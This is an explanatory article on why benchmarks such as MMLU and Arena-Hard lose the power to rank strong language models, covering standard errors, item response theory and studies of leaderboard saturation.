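# Why MMLU, Arena-Hard and similar benchmarks stop separating strong language models

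## What MMLU and Arena-Hard test, and what it means to separate models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text. A developer runs a new model on a benchmark and publishes the score, which readers compare with the scores of rival models, often on a public ranking called a leaderboard.

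The comparison works only while better models get visibly better scores, and on many well-known benchmarks they no longer do. In its essay *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, called the usual kind of reasoning test obsolete. These tests use text-only problems that have easily graded answers and that experts can solve in a few hours. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, and Arena-Hard, a set of user requests from 2024, have very different designs, but both have become much less useful for telling the strongest models apart.

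### MMLU

The letters stand for Massive Multitask Language Understanding. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, released the test in September 2020. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, which range from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law and medicine. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, among them practice material for the US medical licensing exams and for the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for graduate school. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses blindly scores about 25%. An invented question in the style of the medical subjects:

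> A healthy woman breathes fast and deeply for several minutes during a panic attack. What happens in her arterial blood?
>
> (A) Carbon dioxide falls and pH rises.
> (B) Carbon dioxide rises and pH falls.
> (C) Carbon dioxide and pH both fall.
> (D) Carbon dioxide and pH both rise.

The answer is A, because she breathes out carbon dioxide faster than her body makes it, which makes her blood less acidic. The question requires one piece of knowledge and one step of reasoning, and a computer can mark it by comparing a single letter with the answer key. In the original procedure, the model is first given up to five solved questions from the same subject. Its answer is whichever of the four letters it assigns the highest probability. The score is the percentage of correct answers on a test portion of about 14,000 questions. The remaining questions are used as worked examples and for tuning.

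Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU because earlier tests had become too easy for top models. Models beat the human score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, in about a year, and on SuperGLUE, its harder 2019 successor, in about another year. They were also approaching the human score on newer tests of everyday common sense. Models were training on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but the existing tests covered hardly any of the specialist knowledge in them. MMLU was meant to measure that knowledge and show which subjects a model was weak in. Its creators expected it to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

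Language models at the time scored far below the estimated expert level on MMLU. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a much smaller model with extra training on question answering, scored 48.9%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based partly on real exam results and partly on educated guesses. The strongest models now meet or exceed the human level on MMLU, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

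### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard, in full Arena-Hard-Auto, is a set of 500 prompts with no answer key. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how an automated filter picked them from requests that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. On that website, now called Arena, people put one request to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. A prompt might ask for a program that merges two messy spreadsheets, with an explanation of how it treats duplicates. The model under test writes a full answer, and a second language model, called the model judge, compares it with an answer from a fixed baseline model, an early version of GPT-4. The score is the tested model's win rate, roughly the share of comparisons it wins, so a model exactly as good as the baseline scores 50%.

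Arena-Hard was built because static tests no longer separated chatbots. Li and colleagues counted MMLU among the benchmarks that were fast becoming saturated. Experts could write harder questions, but GPQA, a set of 500 graduate-level science questions, cost more than $120,000 to produce. Votes on Chatbot Arena supplied fresh and realistic comparisons, but collecting them was too slow and expensive for developers who wanted to test often. Arena-Hard was meant to stand in for those voters at about $20 per model. LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, announced it in April 2024. The announcement, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, said that a good benchmark should separate models robustly, reflect what people prefer in real use, and change its questions often enough to keep them out of training data. It gave MMLU as an example of a test that falls short.

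MMLU was designed mainly to measure how far models fell short of experts, and in which subjects. It came to be used for ranking closely matched models largely after its release. Arena-Hard was designed for that purpose from the beginning, including for comparing successive versions of one model from a single training run.

### What it means to separate models

Discriminative power is a benchmark's ability to show reliably which of two models is better. Every score depends partly on luck in which questions were chosen. If the makers had chosen different questions of the same kind, each model would have scored a little higher or lower, and a small lead might have vanished or reversed.

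A benchmark separates models only through the questions on which their results differ. Questions that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, don't affect the gaps between scores. *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve models on medical tests, found that questions were concentrated in these two groups. The four leading models disagreed on 445 questions, and only those determined their ranking. MMLU also contains questions that don't separate models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on a different subject, ran 49 models on the 14,042 questions in MMLU's test portion, and all 49 answered 1,032 of them (7.3%) correctly. That share would be much higher for a group made up only of strong models.

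LMSYS points out that a benchmark that confidently ranks the worse of two models first is less useful than one that leaves their order undecided. If two models are equally good, a tie is the correct result, so a narrow spread of scores does not prove that a test is bad.

A test's difficulty alone does not determine whether it separates models, as the invented scores below show. Suppose each test has 2,000 questions, so luck in the choice of questions typically moves a score by about one percentage point.

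| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Model 1 | 31.2% | 94.0% |
| Model 2 | 30.6% | 91.0% |
| Model 3 | 31.8% | 88.0% |
| Model 4 | 30.9% | 85.0% |
| Model 5 | 31.5% | 82.0% |

Test A is hard. No model gets even a third of it right, and the experts score more than 40 points higher. Yet only 1.2 points separate the best model from the worst, which is about what luck alone would produce. Model 3 scores highest, but another model could easily come first on a fresh set of questions. On Test B, all five models score higher than the experts, but the test still separates the models. Each is three points ahead of the next, and that order would very probably hold on a fresh set of questions.

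MMLU was once like Test A for some models. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested three smaller versions of GPT-3, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%. All three did about as well as guessing, so their scores don't show that the biggest was better than the smallest. The full-size GPT-3 scored well above all three on the same test. Discriminative power therefore depends on the models as much as on the questions, and a test that can't separate weak models may still separate stronger ones well.

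For the benchmarks in use today, the concern is with top models, meaning the strongest at a given date, usually the best five on a leaderboard. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines two ways a benchmark can fail to tell its top models apart reliably. It shows *saturation* if their scores are near the highest it allows, and *stagnation* if their scores are still well below that limit. Test A has stagnated. Test B would be saturated if the next five models all scored between 95.2% and 95.9% and no model could be expected to score above 97%.

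That last figure is the *ceiling*, the highest score a benchmark allows in practice. It is nominally 100%, but wrong answer keys can lower it. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives an example from MMLU. The question asks which of four events is a biotic factor, one that involves living things, in the growth of a population. The correct answer is a sudden drop in the animals' food supply, but the key lists the destruction of the ozone layer, so a model that answers correctly loses the point. If 3% of a test's keys were wrong like this, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97%, and a model could score higher only by reproducing some of the errors.

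Whether a benchmark is saturated or stagnant affects what to do next. A stagnant benchmark may start separating models again without any change to its questions. Akhtar and colleagues note that a new kind of model, such as one that reasons at length before it answers, can score well above a group of models that had similar scores. When scores are already near the ceiling, there is no room for this, and the test has to change. In practice, the two cases are hard to tell apart because good estimates of a benchmark's ceiling are rare. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score any model has reached as a stand-in, which means a group of models stuck at 40% is also "at the ceiling". They therefore warn against reading a tight cluster of low scores as a solved task.

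These definitions do not depend on human performance. Akhtar and colleagues leave it out because human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because models can still differ after they pass them. On MMLU, for example, "human level" could mean the crowd workers' 34.5% or the experts' estimated 89.8%. On some tasks, models can also keep improving beyond the best human result. Epoch AI gives the example of benchmarks that measure how much an AI system can speed up numerical programs.

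### Candidate causes

Researchers have put forward several explanations for why benchmarks like these stop separating strong models:

- The questions may have become too easy, so that all top models answer most of them and only a small remainder can tell the models apart.
- The multiple-choice format may let a model reach the right letter by ruling out implausible options, without knowing the answer.
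- A set of user requests may consist mostly of a few kinds of task, such as programming, and so miss differences between models on everything else.
- Wrong answer keys take points from models that answer correctly, which lowers the ceiling and adds noise to the ranking.
- There may be too few questions, in which case luck moves the scores by more than the real differences between the models.
- Models may have met the questions, or close relatives of them, during training; this contact, or *exposure*, can lift a score without any matching gain in ability.

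Several of these can apply at once, and they don't affect the two benchmarks equally. The answer format and answer keys matter only for MMLU, because Arena-Hard has neither answer options nor a key. A narrow mix of tasks is mainly a concern for Arena-Hard, which also has only 500 prompts, compared with about 14,000 test questions in MMLU.

Top models may also all score near the maximum because they have mastered the skill. Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation is a sign of real progress if the benchmark measures a clearly defined ability and measures it well. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether models have mastered the skill. Hendrycks and colleagues faced the same question in 2020, when models had reached human level on GLUE and SuperGLUE. The models were still well below people at understanding language as a whole, so Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the tests were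 missing something important, and wrote MMLU.

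## Statistical theory: how far apart two scores must be

A shortage of questions is the easiest candidate cause to check, because the number of questions and the two models' scores are enough to calculate how large a gap luck could produce.

### The standard error of a score

The calculation treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. A model's published score is then an estimate of the score it would get on the whole pool.

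Let p be the model's chance of answering a randomly drawn question correctly. A correct answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is p. The squared distance from that average is (1 − p)² with probability p, and p² with probability 1 − p. The variance is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

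SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

When two models take the test independently, their variances add:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The standard error of the difference between two similar scores is about 1.41 (√2) times the standard error of either score. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors of the difference only 5% of the time, so a gap larger than that separates the models at 95% confidence.

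The table applies this to models that score around 90%. GPQA Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The Arena-Hard row treats every prompt as a win or a loss and ignores ties. Errors and gaps are in percentage points.

| | Questions | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.7 |
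| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.13 | 3.02 | 5.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 1.34 | 1.90 | 3.7 |

Sampling error alone therefore does not stop MMLU from separating a 90% model from a 91% one, at least if its questions are independent. Where MMLU fails to separate strong models that really differ, something else must be making their scores similar. GPQA Diamond is so small that even a five-point lead could be luck. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, and separating 90% from 91% takes about 6,900, or 35 times as many as GPQA Diamond has.

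These thresholds apply to the gap in the published scores. If the real gap were exactly that large, the published gap would fall short of the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the real gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.0 point on MMLU, 5.3 on Arena-Hard and 8.4 on GPQA Diamond. The separability measure for Arena-Hard requires that two models' 95% confidence intervals not overlap, which is stricter than the test in the table and takes a gap about 1.4 times as large.

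Gaps on a leaderboard must also be wider because readers compare many pairs of models at once. Nine models form 36 pairs, so some gaps will look significant by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, corrected for this when reanalysing nine MMLU scores that Meta had published with its Llama 3 models in 2024. Five of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking remained significant. The other three, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, did not, although each would be significant if tested alone. The 0.8-point gap separated the top two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.9% and GPT-4o at 89.1%.

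The standard error formula is unreliable on very small tests. A model that answers all 20 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, although 20 questions are too few to establish that its true score is 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked the usual intervals on simulated tests with known true scores. (The central limit theorem, or CLT, justifies the figure of 1.96 used in those intervals.) With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20.

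### Comparing models question by question

The thresholds in the table are usually too strict because they are calculated as if the two models had answered separate sets of questions, when both answered the same ones. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both scores drop and the gap between them may hardly change. A paired comparison accounts for this by using the difference between the models on each question.

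Suppose model A answers 910 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 890. The unpaired formula requires a gap of 2.6 points, so a two-point lead is not significant. But suppose the models' results differ on only 60 questions, of which A gets 40 right and B gets 20. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss, and 40 or more heads in 60 tosses is rare, so the lead is significant. If their results differed on 160 questions, with 90 going to A and 70 to B, the scores would be the same but the split could easily be luck.

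The general formula subtracts the part of the variation that the two models share:

Variance of the difference = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances, the standard error of the difference equals that of a single score. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found roughly this pattern on many benchmarks. By that rule of thumb, the gap needed at 90% falls to about 0.5 points on MMLU, 4.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.6 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard figure is the least certain, because Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers. A paired comparison also requires each model's result on every question, but many leaderboards publish only totals.

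Some of the remaining error comes from the models. Many benchmarks let a model write out its answer, choosing words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. MMLU's original procedure has no such randomness. Averaging over several attempts reduces this noise. Miller gives a hypothetical example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. With one attempt per question, the real gap between two models must be 13.2 points for researchers to detect it 80% of the time, but with ten attempts, a gap of 7.5 points is enough.

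Wang found that randomness in the answers usually adds more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must score 11 points apart to be distinguished in an unpaired comparison, and 8 points apart in a paired one. Pairing the results and averaging over repeated answers reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging can't remove the error that comes from the choice of questions.

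Making the questions harder does not make up for having few of them. A single success on a famous open problem would be convincing, because nobody would attribute it to luck. But Wang argues that once models sometimes succeed on a test's tasks, the test needs as many questions as any other. A task that takes a model hours still adds only one right or wrong answer to the score.

### When questions are related

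The standard error is larger when questions are related. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Miller proposes calculating the standard error by cluster, where each cluster is a group of related questions. A cluster counts as one question if the results within it always agree, and the ordinary formula applies if they are unrelated.

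The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, three times the 0.44 that the ordinary formula gives. On MGSM, which repeats the same school maths problems in many languages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed the standard error.

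MMLU's 57 subjects can also act as clusters. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) argues that questions in one subject share their topic, source, authors and format, so the effective sample size is closer to 57 than to 14,042. If MMLU had only 57 independent questions, two models scoring around 90% would have to differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable.

That is probably far too pessimistic for comparing two models. If both score low on law and high on marketing, the effect largely cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The gap needed grows when one model's lead varies from subject to subject. Suppose the 57 subjects were equally large, and take the paired error of 0.25 points from Wang's rule. If the true lead typically varied by 2 points between subjects, the gap needed would be about 0.7 points, the same as in the table. If it varied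 by 4 points, the gap needed would be about 1.15, and 90% and 91% would no longer be separable. Question-level results would show whether 2 or 4 points is closer for a given pair of models.

All of this assumes that the aim is to generalise beyond the questions on the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, or performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, or performance on the wider pool of similar questions. Luck in the choice of questions adds uncertainty only to estimates of generalized accuracy. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. Deciding which model is better beyond GPQA Diamond's 198 questions requires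 generalized accuracy.

### How much one question reveals

Standard errors show whether a given gap is large enough, but they don't explain why models of different ability end up with such similar scores. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, helps with this. It describes how the chance of a correct answer to each question, or item, depends on the ability of whoever takes the test. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, gives the standard two-parameter logistic curve, which can be written as:

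P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance of a correct answer and θ (theta) is the model's ability. The item difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability, and a model has an even chance when θ equals b. The item discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve rises, and the slope at the midpoint is a/4. A model one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly if a is 1, and an 88% chance if a is 2. If a is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well on the question. If the answer key is wrong, a can be negative.

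The information in a question measures how precisely its result helps to locate a model on the ability scale. It is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the result. The slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), which gives:

Information = a²P(1 − P)

The information from a question is highest at P = 0.5, where it equals 0.25a². At P = 0.95 it is 0.0475a², about a fifth as much, and at P = 0.99 it is about a twenty-fifth. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred questions that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly give as much information as about 530 that it answers correctly 95% of the time, or about 2,500 that it answers correctly 99% of the time. Information also depends on the square of the discrimination, a, so halving a leaves a quarter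 of the information.

It may seem odd that easy questions are less informative, since the standard error of a score is smaller at 95% than at 50%. The reason is that the gap between the models shrinks faster than the error does. Take two models whose abilities differ by 0.2, and a test of 1,000 equally difficult questions with a = 1:

| | Scores | Gap | Gap needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
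| Questions matched to the models' ability | 52.5% and 47.5% | 5.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Easy questions | 95.5% and 94.5% | 0.95 points | 1.9 points |

Only the matched questions separate the models, although the easy set is just as long and the difference in ability is the same. MMLU could likewise have a small standard error and still fail to separate strong models, because easy questions could shrink a real difference in ability to a few tenths of a point.

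A test can also get most of its information from a small share of its questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that on AIR-Bench 2024 and two other safety benchmarks, the vast majority of questions carried little information about a model of middling ability, while a few highly discriminating ones supplied most of it. Judging a benchmark by its number of questions can therefore overstate its precision.

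### The effect of guessing

In the two-parameter curve, a very weak model has almost no chance of success. On a four-option question it can guess, so its chance never falls far below 25%. The three-parameter version adds this floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

At θ = b the chance of a correct answer is now halfway between the floor and 100%, or 62.5% with four options. The information becomes:

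Information = a² × (1 − P)/P × ((P − c)/(1 − c))²

Guessing lowers the information because a correct answer is no longer reliable evidence that the model knew it. The table gives the information in units of a², with and without a 25% guessing floor. "Chance of knowing" is the chance of success on the two-parameter curve.

| Chance of knowing | Chance of a correct answer with guessing | Information without guessing | Information with guessing |
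|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.8% | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 95% | 96.3% | 0.048 | 0.035 |

Guessing removes almost nine tenths of the information from a question that is too hard for the model, but only about a quarter when the model nearly always knows the answer. Blind guessing is therefore a poor explanation for why MMLU separates top models poorly, since the easiness of the questions removes far more information.

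Partchev notes that test takers may rule out the least likely options and guess among the rest, in which case their chance of guessing correctly depends on how plausible the wrong options are. If a model could always rule out two of the three wrong options, its chance of guessing correctly would rise to 50%. A question it had a 95% chance of knowing would then carry about half the information it would carry without guessing.

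On some questions, a model's chance of success also has an upper limit below 100%, for instance because the answer key is wrong. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) includes this limit in a four-parameter curve. As a model's chance of success approaches the limit, the information the question gives about its ability falls towards zero. Strong models still lose points on such a question, but how often no longer depends on their ability.

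### Which limit applies to a real benchmark

These formulas describe what would happen if questions were too few, too easy or too open to guessing, but they can't show which of these problems limits a particular benchmark. That depends on the values of a, b and c for its questions, which researchers have to estimate from models' answers, and the estimates can be fragile. Mandujano Reyes fitted the four-parameter curve to the answers of 12 models to 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks. At the ability of the strongest model, 88% of the questions seemed to carry almost no information. Allowing for uncertainty about each question's difficulty reduced that share to 6.5%.

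Twelve models are very few for estimating four values per question. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that the precision of such estimates depends mainly on the number of different models tested. Testing the same model again does not increase that number, and closely related models may not count as independent ones.

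The curves also assume that all the answers depend on a single ability. This is nearly true of MMLU. Across 1,000 openly available models, Paquin and Jain estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in the other subjects. The equation has no term for prior exposure to the questions, so a model that had memorised the answers would appear to have a high θ.

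Total scores leave the same ambiguity. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares older models' scores on MMLU with newer models' scores on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. The newer models scored markedly higher, but the paper argues that without results for individual questions, nobody can tell whether the rise came from greater ability, saturation or exposure to the questions in training.

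## Leaderboard studies: how scores bunch together at the top

Total scores exist for far more benchmarks and models than question-level results do. They show when the best scores on a benchmark drew together and which kinds of benchmark this happens to, but they can't show why.

### MMLU's best scores since 2020

In September 2020, the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MMLU scored 48.9%. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra that December, slightly above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for experts. After that, the top score could rise by at most ten points. In the 2024 scores that Chandrahas reanalysed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 89.9%. Agarwal and Jain (2026) note in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* that several leading models have since passed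 90%.

These scores are not strictly comparable. Google reached 90.0% by having Gemini Ultra answer each question 32 times and taking the most common answer when enough of the attempts agreed. Under the usual procedure, with five worked examples, the model scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. Results can also differ between testers using the same procedure. *GardenBench* (2026) mentions a Gemini model that scored 71.8% in Google's own paper and 65.22% in an outside test, both with five worked examples. Chance in the choice of questions typically shifts an MMLU comparison by less than half a point, so differences in procedure can easily be larger than the gaps between top models.

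Many of the newest models have no published MMLU score. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain found none for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max. The highest score they found among the models they surveyed was 90.6%, from Sarvam-105B, an Indian model that trails GPT-5.6 by 15 points on GPQA Diamond. The omissions may be recent. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists MMLU among the benchmarks developers used when releasing GPT-5.2 (December 2025), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both February 2026), although some of these entries may refer to MMMLU, a translated version.

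Saturation is a likely reason for developers to stop reporting MMLU scores. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) followed the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that once a company's models scored high on a benchmark, the company used it less often or not at all for later models. But Agarwal and Jain caution that a developer may also leave out a score because of cost, strategy or how it wants to position the model. A missing score also doesn't show whether the developer ran the test. Public reports therefore can't settle how well MMLU would separate many of today's strongest models.

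A leaderboard that runs every model in the same way avoids some of these problems. Stanford's HELM project keeps one for MMLU, and Oh (2026), in *Position*, used its results up to the end of 2025 to test how solid the ranking was. For each pair of models, Oh checked three things about the one with the higher average:

- whether its average lead was more than a fifth of the standard deviation of its lead across the 57 subjects;
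- whether it won more than 60% of the subjects;
- whether reversing the order would require removing more than 20% of the subjects.

Oh called a pair fragile if it failed any of the three checks. Fragile pairs were most common among the ten highest-scoring models, and their share fell as Oh widened the comparison to 60 models. Among the top 20, at least 30% of pairs remained fragile when Oh loosened any one threshold. Using as few as seven subjects made little difference.

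The two models in a fragile pair are not necessarily equally good. MMLU has about 250 questions per subject, so chance typically shifts the difference between two models' scores in one subject by about two points. A model whose true ability was half a point higher in every subject would win only about 60% of them and could easily fail the second check. Oh's results do show that the order at the top of MMLU is less secure than the order further down.

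### An index of saturation for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for the same bunching across many benchmarks. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards, then added benchmarks to cover missing types, such as multilingual ones. The final 60 include MMLU, five related benchmarks, and Arena-Hard. A team of 23 researchers recorded the five best scores on each, along with properties such as age, answer format and authorship.

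The study measures bunching with an index that compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. With n questions in the test, the calculation is:

SE of the difference = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the difference

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 if the first and fifth models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

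They had to estimate the error with a formula because few benchmarks come with error estimates. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The index does not account for how close scores are to a benchmark's maximum. On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, the top five were 1.1 points apart at around 79%, and the index is 0.99. The count of 29 therefore includes both saturated benchmarks like Math-500 and stagnant ones like LiveBench.

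Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separated the two by plotting the index against the best score for different kinds of task. The maths benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect best scores. Six of the seven writing benchmarks had a high index, and most had best scores well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that a writing prompt doesn't fully specify what the reader wants, which depends partly on taste, so even a perfect model could not always satisfy the reader. If that is right, tests of open-ended requests, such as Arena-Hard, may have a ceiling well below 100%.

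The evidence for this is thin, though, and noisy grading could also hold scores down. Akhtar and colleagues warn that their error formula suits tests with right and wrong answers, and that scores from a model judge need a separate error estimate. The index is therefore least reliable for benchmarks like Arena-Hard.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate sooner.

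| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | Similar saturation |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Human-written tests last longer than those with machine-written questions | Groups by authorship | Unclear, because the groups differ in age |
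| Closed answer formats saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | All 60 | Slightly more saturation with age; no clear effect of popularity |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 with templates, 46 without | No significant difference |

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average saturation index rose from 0.51 to 0.60 between these groups. The difference is not statistically significant, and it amounts to two or three benchmarks if the study's three age groups were about equally large. Popularity mattered even less. Heavily cited benchmarks tended to have a higher index, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for age. The number of developer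 reports that used a benchmark had almost no relation to its index.

They also fitted a regression that used all the recorded properties together, and it accounted for 88% of the variation in the index. A benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent associations with the index. The close fit is weaker evidence than the 88% figure suggests, because the regression used nine kinds of property and only 60 benchmarks, some of them closely related, such as MMLU and its translations.

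Benchmarks with more questions had a lower index. Statistical theory predicts this, but the index is also calculated partly from the number of questions. If the top five models had identical scores on two tests, all between 89% and 91%, the index would be 0.95 for a test with 500 questions and 0.80 for one with 10,000. Some of the association therefore comes from the formula, and the study can't show how much would remain without it.

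If models score well because the questions were in their training data, keeping test sets private should slow saturation. Akhtar and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, and their June 2026 slides list private test sets first among things that do not prevent saturation. But their study had only four private benchmarks, too few to distinguish a large protective effect from none. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so four chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, the difference from the public ones would not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

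The comparison of answer formats is stronger. It covers 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options and 31 open-ended ones, and the two groups do not differ significantly in age. Open-ended benchmarks saturated about as often as those with fixed options. This is evidence against multiple choice being the main reason benchmarks stop working, and it is consistent with Arena-Hard, which is open-ended and also stopped separating strong models. The comparison could still miss a moderate effect, because with groups this small, the saturation rates would have to differ by about 25 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

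The two groups also differ in content. Open-ended benchmarks include programming tasks and maths problems as well as factual questions, and multiple-choice benchmarks have their own mix of subjects. These differences could hide an effect of format. Experiments that change the format of the same questions avoid this problem.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, whose questions come from large numbers of workers who need not be specialists. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were also older, which could explain the difference. If every benchmark saturated after exactly five years, regardless of who wrote it, more of the crowdsourced benchmarks would have passed that age, so they would still have the higher saturation rate.

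Comparing benchmarks of similar age removes most of this distortion, and the expert-written ones still had lower saturation. But dividing 60 benchmarks by both authorship and age leaves few in each group. Machine-written benchmarks also had low saturation, but they are recent, so nearly all the same doubts apply.

Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an expert-written benchmark that stayed unsaturated for years. In their slides, they use its first version as an example of stagnation that can end after an advance in how models are built. Agarwal and Jain report that GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on the harder second version by August 2026.

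### How much depends on the formula

The ordinary standard error divides by the number of questions, but the index divides by the square root of that number, so a test with 14,042 questions counts as if it had only about 118. Akhtar and colleagues did this to keep test length from dominating the result.

If the first and fifth models on MMLU scored 91% and 90%, the published index would be about 0.93, or very high saturation. Calculated with the full number of questions, it would be about 0.0003, or very low. By the ordinary calculation, a gap of 0.7 points is enough to separate two models at this level, so the published index would give its highest saturation rating to a benchmark that separates its first and fifth models.

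Related questions justify counting fewer questions than a test contains, but taking the square root reduces the count much more than measured corrections do. On DROP, a reading test among the 60 benchmarks, Miller's correction for shared passages tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to cutting 9,622 questions to about 1,000. The square root cuts them to 98. It also cuts Math-500 to about 22 questions, although that test's problems are not grouped around shared texts.

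The next table gives recalculated index values for five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as illustrations. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult expert questions.

| | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Published index | Index with all questions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
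| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.0001 |
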